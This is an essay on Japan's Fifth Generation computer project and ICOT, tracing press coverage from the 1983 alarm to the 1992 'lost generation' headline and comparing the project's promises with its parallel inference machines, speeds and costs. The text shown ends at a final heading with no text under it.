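# The New York Times on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981–1992

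## What the Fifth Generation project set out to do

In 1982 the Japanese government set out to build computers that could reason, through a research programme called the Fifth Generation project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched and funded it, and a new institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran it. The plan called for ten years of work on machines in which many processors would work in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The announcement caused alarm abroad, and the best-known expression of that alarm was a 1983 book by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Several governments responded with programmes of their own.

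The New York Times followed the project from that early alarm on, mainly through its technology reporter Andrew Pollack. In June 1992, with the project's ten years nearly over, the paper said in a headline that the "Fifth Generation" had become Japan's lost generation.

### Why a fifth generation

Earlier generations of computers were usually defined by their components. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reprinted the list given by Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC, the Japanese computing centre that made the preparatory study: vacuum tubes for the first generation, transistors and diodes for the second, integrated circuits for the third, and very densely packed chips for the fourth. But Yamadori also allowed for a generation "third and a half". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, pointed out that IBM's new product families had marked off the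 early generations, that IBM had since upgraded its machines with little change of design, and that some people doubted there had been a fourth generation at all.

The Japanese planners kept the numbering but used "fifth generation" to mean a new computer design. Nearly all computers then carried out small steps one after another, following a design that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. A fifth-generation machine would have many processors working in parallel, and its basic operation would be drawing an inference from stored knowledge.

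In the mid-1970s, MITI had asked JIPDEC to look into a computer that would break with existing theory. A committee from universities, industry and government laboratories then met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. According to Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project and whose account Kahaner also reprinted, Japan's national projects had existed to help industry catch up. Japanese computers had by then drawn level with the best foreign ones, and officials were discussing whether national projects should instead produce new science for the world, despite the risk of failure.

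National pride mattered too. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who did much to create the field of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that many people, including Japanese, thought Japan's success had relied too much on imported science for the country to respect itself or be respected by others. He saw the project as an attempt to break the habit of copying.

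Gaines offered a more commercial explanation. He argued that chip factories would soon produce more than professional users could absorb, and that only the consumer market was large enough to take the surplus. Ordinary people would buy that many computers only if they could use them without training, so the research agenda became speech, pictures and stored expertise. This is Gaines's own reconstruction, and Furukawa's account of the committee's reasoning contains nothing so specific. The two explanations are compatible, though, since a ministry of trade and industry had reason to care about both.

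### The institute and its borrowed staff

ICOT opened in April 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had resigned from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory to lead it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) described a visit that August in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their book. Forty researchers sat at long tables in one room, with a few small computers in a corner and terminals to a larger machine elsewhere. Fuchi wanted nobody over thirty-five. Most of the staff came on three-year loans from eight companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba). Others came from the national telephone company's laboratory and MITI's.

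Some of the firms that lent researchers to the project expected it to become an international embarrassment and sent people only under pressure from MITI. The friction that followed in the first two months led other researchers to complain to Fuchi. Fuchi was also in a hurry. When the hardware committee brought him a two-year plan for the first prototype, which its members already thought reckless, he told them to try for a year and a half.

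The loans gave ICOT trained engineers and let the companies bring back the results, but they suited some of the project's aims better than others. McCarthy, whose field was common-sense reasoning by machines, visited ICOT and asked who was working on it. He was told that no one was, and he doubted that engineers on loan for three years were the right people for it.

### Logic programming

The planners chose logic programming as the link between the hardware and the software. In an ordinary program the programmer writes out the steps that the computer must take. In a logic program the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer looks for a proof of whatever the user asks. Here is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, with two facts and one rule:

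```
parent(haru, ken).
parent(ken, mio).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

In the facts, Haru is a parent of Ken, and Ken is a parent of Mio. Under the rule, X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A user can type `grandparent(haru, Who)` to ask for Haru's grandchild.

The machine works backwards from the question. It matches the question to the rule, which leaves two smaller questions: who is Haru's child, and who is that person's child? The first fact supplies Ken, the second supplies Mio, and the machine answers `Who = mio`, although the program doesn't state that answer anywhere. If the program had first listed another child of Haru's who had no children, the machine would have reached a dead end, gone back and tried Ken.

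Each successful match counts as one logical inference, so this answer took three. The project measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

With thousands of facts and rules, the search branches in many directions. This was part of the attraction, because different processors can follow different branches at the same time, or work on different conditions of the same rule. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, explain that researchers saw logic programs as well suited to parallel machines because their meaning is clean and the order of execution can be flexible. An ordinary program is much harder to divide among processors because the programmer has usually specified the order of the steps.

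The choice of logic programming was slightly at odds with the wish for original Japanese science, because Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had developed it. The first version of Prolog dates from 1972. McCarthy reported that some Japanese university scientists thought the project still relied too much on the West for its ideas.

### Expert systems and the case for speed

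An expert system is a program that applies if–then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. A system for mechanics might contain this rule: if the engine turns over but does not start, and there is fuel in the tank, then suspect the ignition. A useful system has hundreds of rules or more. The conclusion of one becomes a condition of the next, so "suspect the ignition" might trigger a rule about testing the spark plugs.

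This closely resembles the Prolog program, and the project's reasoning rested on that resemblance. If expertise consists of rules, applying it is inference. On a slow machine, a large rule base means long waits for the user. A very fast machine could search far more knowledge in the same time, and the planners hoped this would let it handle problems well outside one specialist's narrow field. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), summed up the hope in The New York Review of Books in October 1983 as ultrarapid inference from masses of stored knowledge.

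The argument assumes that limited speed and too little knowledge held these programs back. McCarthy disagreed. He considered building parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that it would succeed, whereas common-sense knowledge and reasoning needed fundamental discoveries, which nobody could schedule. A faster machine reaches the same conclusions sooner, but it can't apply what every child knows about the world until someone works out how to write that knowledge down.

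### What the planners promised

The public descriptions went well beyond inference. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the machines would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. Automatic translation was to reduce misunderstanding between peoples. Some goals were numerical, including a 100,000-word Japanese–English dictionary and translation with 90 per cent accuracy. Such claims also came from within the project. Gaines quotes Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired ICOT's main committee, as writing of systems in which "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being".

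The committee's technical proposal was much narrower. Furukawa's summary of it describes parallel hardware, inference over knowledge bases, and a logic language joining hardware to software. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* names the same elements and does not mention conversation or translation. However, both texts date from the project's last years, when its leaders had reason to remember the more attainable goals. McCarthy called the official phrase for the project, "knowledge information processing", a vague term that promised important advances towards artificial intelligence but committed nobody to any specific performance.

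Fuchi's own claims were more guarded than those in the brochures. He told Creative Computing (1984) that he had long been "very skeptical" about artificial intelligence, though he had never thought it impossible.

The committee divided the ten years into three phases:

- three years, from fiscal 1982, for research on the basic technologies;
- four years for small and medium-sized subsystems;
- three years for a complete prototype, with about a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to one billion LIPS.

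Foreign readers often had trouble telling what the plan included. MITI was also funding a separate eight-year project, begun in January 1982, to build a conventional supercomputer for scientific arithmetic, and Gaines complained that much of the press lumped the two together. Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, for example, lists supercomputers like those of the American firms Control Data and Cray Research among the Fifth Generation project's goals. This made the threat look more immediate to business readers than it was, because supercomputers already had a market and reasoning machines barely did.

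### The alarm abroad

Japan presented its plans to foreign scientists and officials at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation in ICOT's own archive, visiting government delegations concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computers. Such an archive is likely to preserve flattering judgements, but Gaines, writing from Canada, also recalled shock. Japanese firms had already beaten Western ones in cars and semiconductors, so people took their planning seriously.

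Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge would become the chief source of national wealth and that the Japanese had been the first to act on this. They predicted that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business, and that by the mid-1990s it might hold an "unequivocal advantage". They said the United States had no plan and urged it to begin one at once. Birss called the book a "call to arms" in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a newspaper review of the British edition.

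Feigenbaum had a commercial interest in his forecast. He had led one of the main groups that pioneered expert systems, and *Edward A. Feigenbaum*, a short biography from the IEEE Computer Society, credits him with founding two expert-systems companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Both stood to gain if governments and firms came to believe that knowledge-based software would decide which nations prospered. That does not make the forecast wrong, and McCarthy agreed that expert systems had begun to produce results that companies would pay for, but Feigenbaum's interest is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

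Such support was mixed. McCarthy expected this kind of software to grow in importance but doubted that it would dominate computing on the book's timetable. He also thought Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their own governments. He observed that press interest in artificial intelligence seemed to run in a seven-year cycle, with every editor wanting a story for a while and then suddenly tiring of the subject. Weizenbaum was harsher. He expected some remarkable Japanese hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought the project was very unlikely to succeed fully if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He recalled that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had announced in 1958 that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

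### The programmes that followed

Thirteen American computer and semiconductor companies moved first, forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency. Clifford put its planned budget at $50 million to $100 million a year. William Norris, the chairman of Control Data and the consortium's main promoter, said the need for it came principally from "the Japanese threat". He was also concerned about other threats, including scarce capital. A Senate aide suggested to Clifford that the strength of IBM and AT&T, neither of which joined, had also stirred interest in the consortium.

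The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Like the Japanese project, it aimed at machine intelligence, but with military uses such as a self-driving vehicle.

Japan invited Britain to take part in the project, and a British mission attended the Tokyo conference, but the mission concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach at home. This led to the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who had chaired the committee that proposed it.

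The computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens set up a joint research centre in Munich, and the European Community created ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different countries to do research together. According to the evaluation in ICOT's archive, there had been almost no such contact across European borders before the Tokyo conference. Körner and colleagues consider ESPRIT the most important foreign response and trace the European Union's present research framework programmes to it.

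## What the newspaper reported, and when

American readers mostly saw the project described as a threat, and Feigenbaum did much to present it that way. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that he gave an invited address at the Tokyo conference of October 1981, praising the plan and calling for more international collaboration. He then went home and toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. Garvey's explanation is that the Pentagon had cut its AI funding in the 1970s, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and was unlikely to fund the same promise twice, but might pay to stop Japan from getting there first.

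Feigenbaum, who is not a neutral judge, later said that his book with McCorduck had "a huge influence" on the start of Strategic Computing because it won over congressional staff. The book's warning gave a date, the mid-1990s, but no way to measure an "unequivocal advantage." The Japanese plan, as Garvey points out, did not include any commercial products, so there would be no sales figures to test the warning against either.

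### Early doubts in print

Objections to the project were published almost as early as warnings about it. In April 1983 Edward Edelson, the science editor of New York's Daily News, published two articles on the Japanese challenge. The second reported both Feigenbaum's warning and the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz's opinion that the project's goals were unrealistic. It survives in a transcription by rbielak, in *Blast from the past*. Weizenbaum's attack followed in October.

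McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* took longer to appear, and his forecast changed between two drafts. In the draft of 3 September 1983, he wrote that he could not be optimistic about the project's achieving common-sense reasoning. In the draft of 23 November, he added "in the time set" and now called the wider goal, a shift of computing towards the intelligent processing of knowledge, doubtful "as a 10 year effort". This gave his forecast a deadline of 1992, but it still could not be fully tested because, he said, the planners had defined neither the level of intelligence they wanted nor the applications. His other forecast, that the parallel machines would work, was much easier to check.

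In one of the notes to himself at the end of the September draft, he remarked that journalists hold readers' attention by threatening them with death. By November he had turned this into a complaint about "apocalyptic language" which implied that only one country's computer industry could survive. He also argued against an American crash programme on the model of the Moon landings, because AI researchers, unlike the Apollo planners, could not see how to reach their goal without new scientific discoveries. His review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck appeared in the April 1984 issue of the magazine Reason, and the text also circulated in an electronic discussion group for AI researchers.

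It is harder to establish how much The New York Times itself printed about the project in these years. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined the newspaper's abstracts, short descriptions of its articles, from 1956 to 1986. They found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977, with interest rising in the early 1980s. This count is a poor guide to how often the newspaper covered the Fifth Generation project, because an abstract could describe the project simply as a Japanese attempt to build a better computer, without mentioning AI.

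### August 1984: "Japan Appears To Falter"

Pollack's 1984 article carried the headline "Japan Appears To Falter Attempting To Create New Computer". On 15 August, Laws (1984) summarised it in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* for the discussion group that had circulated McCarthy's review. The details below come from that summary, so the wording outside quotation marks is Laws's and not necessarily Pollack's.

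Fuchi told Pollack that the project had drastically cut the budget for its vision, speech understanding and translation goals. It kept its core programme of reasoning, understanding written language, and software that would help write other software. ICOT had finished the first phase on schedule, producing a database machine and a machine that drew inferences one at a time. Funding for the second phase, which was to produce the parallel machine, was down by half.

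Laws does not say which figure was halved. Project officials defended the reduction by calling the original proposals too generous, which suggests that the cut was to the planned budget rather than to ICOT's existing spending. The wider budget supports this reading. The government was trying to reduce a large deficit and had ruled out spending increases for everything except defence and foreign aid. MITI's total high-technology budget had fallen by 20 per cent in three years, but the ministry had continued to favour this project.

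The officials also argued that it was natural for vague early goals to become narrower, and that several private companies were working on the abandoned problems anyway. Fuchi added that money had not been the main difficulty. "I personally felt it was rather difficult to spend 100 billion yen," he said. (That was a little over $400 million at the time.) Qualified people were harder to find. ICOT had 50 researchers and wanted 100 by the following year, but Japan had few AI specialists and the companies were reluctant to lend more.

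The eight companies were already supplying staff and building machines, but they did not want to make up the missing money for speculative long-term research, and Fuchi feared that corporate money would restrict what ICOT could work on. An official at Fujitsu, Japan's largest computer company, expected the project to produce technology for the 1990s but said, "we need products for our customers before the 1990s."

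Most of this is what Pollack's sources told him, and much of it is about the present. Few of the statements are forecasts. ICOT hoped to double its staff within a year, a forecast with both a number and a date. The Fujitsu official named a decade but nothing measurable. Laws also passes on two warnings without attribution: that the project would have less opportunity to try different approaches, and that dead ends in the second phase might jeopardize the third. These may be Pollack's own judgements or those of someone he interviewed. The second warning had an implied date, since the third phase was due to begin in 1989, but it was so conditional that hardly any outcome could have proved it wrong.

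"Falter", the newspaper's own word, was strong for a project that had just met its first deadline, although the cuts partly supported it and "appears" softened it.

### The same project, seen by an optimist

In the same month Dario Robertson published a much more favourable account in East Asian Executive Reports, a Washington periodical for business readers. The newsletter Technical Japanese Translation (1984) reprinted it, slightly abridged, in September. Robertson wrote that Japanese AI research was making "striking new advances" that rivalled those of the best American and English laboratories. He recommended Japanese AI companies to investors, partly because the industry was so undeveloped. He thought it was about where the American industry had been in 1980, and expected it to grow much faster in its first four years because it could use published research and license foreign software.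 His forecast was more specific than most, since it gave a period and a growth rate to compare with.

Robertson and Pollack's sources disagreed most about money. Robertson gave MITI's baseline budget as $450 million over ten years. Only a tenth was for the first phase, and he described the rest as "conservatively deferred" until development costs rose. MITI expected the companies to match its funding in the second and third phases, which would bring the total to between $850 million and $1 billion. Robertson did not mention a cut. Pollack reported that the second phase was losing half its funding and that the companies were unwilling to contribute. Both reports could have been accurate, since Robertson was giving the ministry's plan and Pollack was reporting what had happened to it. But an investor who read only Robertson would have expected a project at least twice the size of the one Fuchi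 described.

Robertson and Laws also differ on the hardware. Robertson wrote that ICOT had announced in December 1983 that part of a parallel inference machine was complete. Laws lists a sequential machine among the results of the first phase and puts the parallel one in the second. A sequential machine would have fitted the project's timetable better, so Robertson or his source may have confused the sequential machine, which was the first step, with the parallel machine, which was the final goal.

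Both accounts describe a shortage of staff. Robertson called the lack of software engineers trained in AI the industry's most significant bottleneck, and reported that graduate students on short contracts were doing much of the companies' research. He had reason to play this down in an article that recommended the industry to investors, so his agreement with Fuchi makes the shortage one of the better-supported facts about the project in 1984. He also raised a technical doubt about Prolog. MITI's own Electrotechnical Laboratory, where Fuchi had worked, was instead designing a parallel computer for Lisp, the main language of American AI research. Robertson thought most foreign researchers would agree with that choice, because Lisp was far more flexible for representing complex knowledge.

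Another interview with Fuchi appeared in August 1984 in Creative Computing, a magazine for computer hobbyists. He focused on the long term and warned Americans against copying Japan's methods literally, since the Japanese had criticisms of their own. He also hoped that children would one day use computers through natural language without learning to program. The cuts he had described to Pollack spared the work on written language but reduced the work on speech, so part of that hope was now further off, at least in ICOT's own research.

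### The paper's tone after 1986

A study by Fast and Horvitz provides a broader record of how the Times wrote about AI from 1986 on. They collected the full text of more than three million articles, from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, and picked out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. They paid three people to rate each paragraph on two five-point scales, one for how closely it related to AI and the other for how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. The raters also marked whether the paragraph expressed any of a list of hopes and concerns. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs with little relevance to AI, grouped the rest by article, and counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint.

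Over the thirty years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles that expressed concern about lack of progress was highest in 1988. The share of all the paper's articles that discussed AI fell from about 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. McCarthy remarked that press interest in AI ran in a seven-year cycle. The editors did tire of the subject, as he expected, but a seven-year cycle should have brought them back to it around 1990, and Fast and Horvitz found no dramatic rise in coverage until late 2009.

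As an example of the worry in 1988, they quote a Times passage about a "retrenchment" in the AI industry, which had failed to live up to its promises of machines that could recognise objects or reason like a human. They don't name the reporter, and the passage does not mention Japan.

These results describe tone, not accuracy, so a paragraph that confidently reported a forecast would count as optimistic whether or not the forecast came true. The ratings also do not separate a reporter's opinion from that of the people quoted. The Fujitsu official's two sentences in 1984 would have been difficult to score for this reason. The first was hopeful about the project, the second was impatient with it, and neither was Pollack's view. The readers agreed about 70 per cent of the time when they had to tell optimism from pessimism.

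The figures for particular concerns need more caution. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present even if only one of the three readers had marked it. They checked this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. They did not report a similar check for the concern about lack of progress. The 1988 finding is believable because it fits what was happening in the industry, but it may rest on few articles.

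The full-text study also begins in January 1986, too late for the period that matters most here. By then the early alarm was over, Pollack had reported the cuts, and the project was in its second phase. One 1986 sentence that Fast and Horvitz reprint is close to the project's own reasoning. It suggested that parallel processing in real time "may be the computational key" to creating artificial intelligence, and conceivably to controlling President Reagan's planned missile defences. The sentence gave no date and was hedged with "may", so it could not be tested. McCarthy had already rejected much the same idea in his review.

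### From Argonne to the "lost generation"

In October 1989 ICOT showed its work to American scientists and reporters for the first time, at Argonne National Laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the new computer had impressed the experts but did not stretch the limits of AI as much as people had anticipated. The paper described the original plan as a multibillion-dollar campaign to build a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The early publicity had indeed promised speech, though Pollack had reported the cuts to speech research five years before. But the paper greatly overstated the cost, which even Robertson's highest total put at $1 billion, and so it compared the machine with a larger project than the one Japan had paid for.

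The New York Times published Pollack's closing article in June 1992 under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Only the headline and date can safely be reported here. Garvey's history covers the American verdict on the project but does not discuss the article. The headline doesn't show whom Pollack quoted, which of the project's goals he had in mind or what credit he gave it, and at most newspapers an editor writes the headlines. The headline is a judgement on the project rather than a forecast, and whether it is fair depends on the standard used.

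Foreign scientists who evaluated the project that same month were arguing about this. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that an economist would have to call it a total failure, because its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. He thought this was the wrong test for basic research, and complained that the public had mistaken the project's vision for its final targets. That complaint is too easy on the planners, who had given the public the vision, in some cases with figures attached. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, accepted that ICOT had not solved "the AI problem" and so could not expect the world's press to treat it as an unqualified success, but he added that nobody else had solved it either. Shapiro (1992) thought ICOT had reached its technological goals without showing that logic programming was clearly better than the alternatives. These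 evaluators were mostly sympathetic to the project. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as something like psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, with one speaker after another urging them to keep ICOT open.

Eight years before the 1992 "lost generation" headline, Pollack reported in the Times that the project was giving up much of its work on vision, speech and translation, that it could not find enough researchers, and that its industrial partners wanted something sooner. This is the most informative Times article for which a detailed record exists. Comparing only the alarm of 1983 with the headline of 1992 leaves it out, and makes the coverage look like a shift from hype to failure. Other publications had printed more basic objections even before Pollack's article.

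If Laws summarised the 1984 article fairly, the only troubles it described were shortages of money and people. His summary includes nothing like McCarthy's objection about common sense. A reader of the Times could reasonably have concluded that the project would reach its goals if Japan funded it properly.

Garvey argues that after Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, many American computer scientists rewrote history by claiming they had never taken the project seriously. For some, that claim was plainly untrue. He contrasts the hysterical tone of a letter that David Brandin, the president of the main American society for computing, published in 1982 with the sober assessment in a book Brandin co-wrote five years later. But Schwartz and Weizenbaum had publicly expressed doubts in 1983, and McCarthy had done so in April 1984, so they were not rewriting history. Garvey is more convincing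 when he says that Americans judged their own programmes more gently. He cites a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered that programme a success because "We've got the money."

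## What the project delivered

The planners had made at least one measurable promise, which concerned speed. A workstation of the early 1980s ran at about 100,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS), and the planners wanted a final prototype 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, at between 100 million and one billion LIPS. To get there in ten years, they would have to double the speed every year for the lower figure, or multiply it by about 2.5 every year for the higher one.

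### How fast the machines ran

In October 1989 ICOT showed a 16-processor machine, about the size of two refrigerators, at Argonne. It also had a 64-processor machine in Japan, which the Japanese said was too heavy to bring. Chris Mead, the editor of Japan High Tech Review, told the Los Angeles Times that 64 was "quite a step down" from the 1,000 processors first promised. Ewing Lusk of Argonne, one of the hosts, thought the project was "pretty much on track". Lusk had the better argument, because the plan scheduled the large prototype for the last phase, which had only just begun.

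By the end of that phase ICOT had five models of its parallel inference machine, or PIM. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors. PIM/m and PIM/c had 256 each, and two small models had 16 each. No single machine had a thousand processors, but the five together had 1,056.

MITI's evaluation committee published the speeds in March 1993, in *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (the project's final evaluation report). The report gave peaks of 156 million LIPS for PIM/p and 153 million for PIM/m, about a hundred times the speed of a large general-purpose computer. ICOT had therefore exceeded the lower target of 100 million LIPS by about half but fallen far short of a billion. The PIM/p peak was about 1,500 times the starting figure of 100,000 LIPS, so speed had almost doubled each year over the project's eleven years, which included a one-year extension.

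These peak speeds look more like calculations than measurements. An appendix to the report lists each processor at 300,000 to 600,000 LIPS and gives the total for PIM/p as a rough estimate. Dividing 153 million by 256 gives just under 600,000, and dividing 156 million by 512 gives just over 300,000. The totals therefore seem to be one processor's speed multiplied by the number of processors, with no allowance for time processors spend waiting for one another. ICOT's 1992 information sheet, *What is PIM?*, uses the same range but gives about 250 million for PIM/p. The sheet's processor speeds come from a tiny program that joins two lists.

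In useful programs, processors do have to wait, so 256 of them run a program less than 256 times as fast as one. The ministry's committee reported speedups of more than 200 times for a theorem prover, 166 for a circuit simulator, 92 for a program that lays out the wiring on chips, and about 85 for one that compares proteins. Those are good results for work that doesn't divide neatly. But the committee overstated the results when it said that ICOT had confirmed nearly proportional gains up to about a thousand processors, because ICOT had no machine that large to test.

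The unit of measurement, logical inferences per second (LIPS), had changed too. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, one of the foreign evaluations of 1992, Sten-Åke Tärnlund accepted that ICOT had exceeded its target but remarked that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". He did not explain, but ICOT had changed its programming language since setting the target.

### The logic that the new language gave up

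Körner and colleagues trace the change to a visit to ICOT by Ehud Shapiro, who later evaluated the project. During the visit, he developed a language called Concurrent Prolog. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda simplified this and similar languages into Guarded Horn Clauses, and Takashi Chikayama built KL1 on it. KL1 became the language of all the parallel machines.

All these languages use a method called committed choice. Each rule begins with a test called a guard. The machine takes the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the alternatives. Prolog keeps the alternatives, so in the example of Haru's family it could try a childless son or daughter first and still go back to find the grandchild. A committed-choice program written the same way could choose the childless son or daughter and report that there is no grandchild.

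Any answer such a program finds still follows from its facts and rules. But the program can now fail even when an answer exists, so the programmer can't simply write down what is true and leave the search to the machine. Being able to do so had been much of the appeal of logic programming.

ICOT had good reasons to accept the loss. A parallel computer's operating system consists of many processes that exchange messages, and a process can't easily take back a message that another has already acted on. With committed choice, the machine also doesn't have to keep a record of every untried alternative across hundreds of processors. A KL1 inference therefore takes less work than a Prolog inference, which may be what Tärnlund had in mind. He acknowledged that the concurrent languages departed from the original idea of logic programming, but he thought their solutions could be restated in logic.

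Programmers were productive in the new language, KL1. According to the ministry's committee, ICOT finished the first version of its parallel operating system, about 44,000 lines of KL1, roughly half a year after completing the experimental machine for it. Bibel took the volume of software at ICOT as proof that logic improves software production "by orders of magnitude", but some of the improvement must have come from the features that made KL1 less like logic.

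### What became of the promised abilities

The table below sets the advertised goals against what ICOT had by March 1993.

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Very fast parallel inference | Delivered, at the lower end of the target |
| A knowledge-base machine | The PIMs, with disks and a parallel database program |
| Conversation in ordinary language | Trial systems and language tools, but no finished interface |
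| Understanding of speech and pictures | Dropped |
| Translation with 90 per cent accuracy | Dropped |
| A Japanese–English dictionary of 100,000 words | A dictionary of about 100,000 words for processing Japanese |
| Learning | Theoretical work only |
| Software that writes software | An experimental system |

It is less clear when the project dropped some of its goals. At the closing conference in June 1992, Fuchi said that the planners had removed machine translation from the goals before the launch because companies had already started on simple systems of their own. He said they had also removed much of the pattern recognition work because MITI had already run a ten-year project on it. Kahaner reproduced the speech with his own assessment in Yamamoto and Barron's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992), a quarterly of the US Office of Naval Research.

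That account is simpler than the one Fuchi gave Pollack in 1984, when he described drastic cuts to vision, speech and translation two years into the project. The committee's account is closer to the 1984 version, because it lists speech and images among the original research topics and describes a gradual narrowing. The planners may well have given up on a complete translation system early, with ICOT winding down the underlying research later. When MITI approved the final phase, the trade publication Tech Monitor still told its readers to expect a machine that could interpret human speech.

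ICOT kept working on written language for longer. Until about the middle of the project, it built trial systems that held conversations using carefully chosen sentences. The committee wrote that these experiments had shown the need for an enormous amount of background knowledge about the world, more than ICOT could collect. This was close to the obstacle McCarthy described in 1983. ICOT turned to grammar rules and software tools, and looked to others for the knowledge, including the American research consortium MCC, whose Cyc project aimed to write down encyclopaedic knowledge in a form computers could use.

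Some of ICOT's best results were on problems that the early publicity had hardly mentioned. Its theorem prover settled some open questions about quasigroups. A finite quasigroup can be written as a square table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, and mathematicians ask which sizes of table can satisfy certain extra equations. On 256 processors, one version of the prover was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as OTTER, a leading program from Argonne, on a Sun workstation. Not all of the speedup came from the hardware, since the prover was already two to five times as fast as OTTER on a single PIM processor. The committee credited a new method that needed far less memory and computation.

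Another program, HELIC-II, suggested which laws might apply to a criminal case. It searched for similar past cases, reused the reasoning courts had applied in them, and then applied the rules in the statutes. Searching the past cases took more than two hours on one processor and about three minutes on 64. The program could answer some questions from Japan's bar examination. ICOT's Go program played like an average amateur and came fourth in the 1992 world computer Go championship.

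Few people outside ICOT used any of these programs seriously. Shapiro blamed this partly on the short time left to develop applications once the machines were ready, but mainly on the artificial setting in which they were developed. He thought the people who needed an application should develop it where they needed it.

### Why ordinary computers caught up

PIM processors had special instructions for running KL1, but each was only three to six times as fast as the 100,000-LIPS workstation the project started from. The rest of the gain came from the number of processors. With 512 processors each three times as fast, or 256 each six times as fast, the total improvement over eleven years was about 1,500-fold.

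Commercial microprocessors were improving much faster than ICOT's machines. Chip makers sold enough processors to afford a new design every few years, and each new chip sped up programs that customers already owned. ICOT's engineers had to design processors for a handful of machines, then write the basic software before anyone could use them. By the time the machines and software were ready, an ordinary workstation with a good compiler could do much of the same work for far less money.

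A better program could also achieve much of the gain that came from parallel hardware. In one of the committee's comparisons, ICOT's equation solver took 443 minutes on the hardest problem with one processor and 66 with 16. A solver by a researcher named Backelin took 90 minutes without parallel processing, so most of the time saved by using 16 processors only made up for ICOT's slower program.

The 1992 evaluators already saw the difficulty with ICOT's reliance on its own hardware. Bibel asked whether general-purpose parallel machines might have served as well or better, and thought that nobody could yet answer. Tärnlund defended ICOT's choice to build its own machines, but pointed out that using more commercial equipment would have let other scientists repeat the results. Kahaner reported that ICOT's software was unusable outside Japan because it needed ICOT's machines. MITI had decided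 to give away more than 70 large programs with their source code, but they were of little use to anyone without the hardware.

ICOT therefore spent the two years after the main project moving its work to ordinary computers. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, compared the PIMs with KLIC, a version of KL1 for UNIX workstations. When a program ran on several workstations at once, KLIC's speed depended entirely on the general-purpose software that carried messages between them. The PIMs had their own network for this. That was an advantage of purpose-built hardware, but it did not persuade the manufacturers to sell such machines.

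### What it cost

Published figures for the project's cost range from about $300 million to $1 billion, mainly because writers count different things. The $850 million figure, sometimes described as money set aside, matches the lower total that Robertson gave in 1984, which included hoped-for contributions from companies.

The government's own spending is better documented. Both the ministry's committee and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page from Japan's main computing society, give about ¥54 billion over eleven years. Another figure, ¥57 billion, covers the years to 1994 and includes follow-on work.

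The yen rose sharply during the project, so the dollar figures are confusing. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converted ¥54.15 billion to $416.54 million, at ¥130 to the dollar. Others give about $320 million for a slightly larger yen total. The ¥100 billion that Fuchi mentioned in 1984 was also worth a little over $400 million at the time. Someone comparing only the dollar figures might think ICOT had spent its full budget, when in yen it had spent about half.

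The project cost an average of almost ¥5 billion a year. A figure of ¥7.2 million for 1991, the most expensive year, has circulated online, but it must be an error, probably for ¥7.2 billion. Even ¥7.2 billion would have been only about a third of one per cent of what the Japanese electronics industry spent on research in 1990. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, the American reply, cost more than twice as much as ICOT at any of these exchange rates.

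### The argument over success

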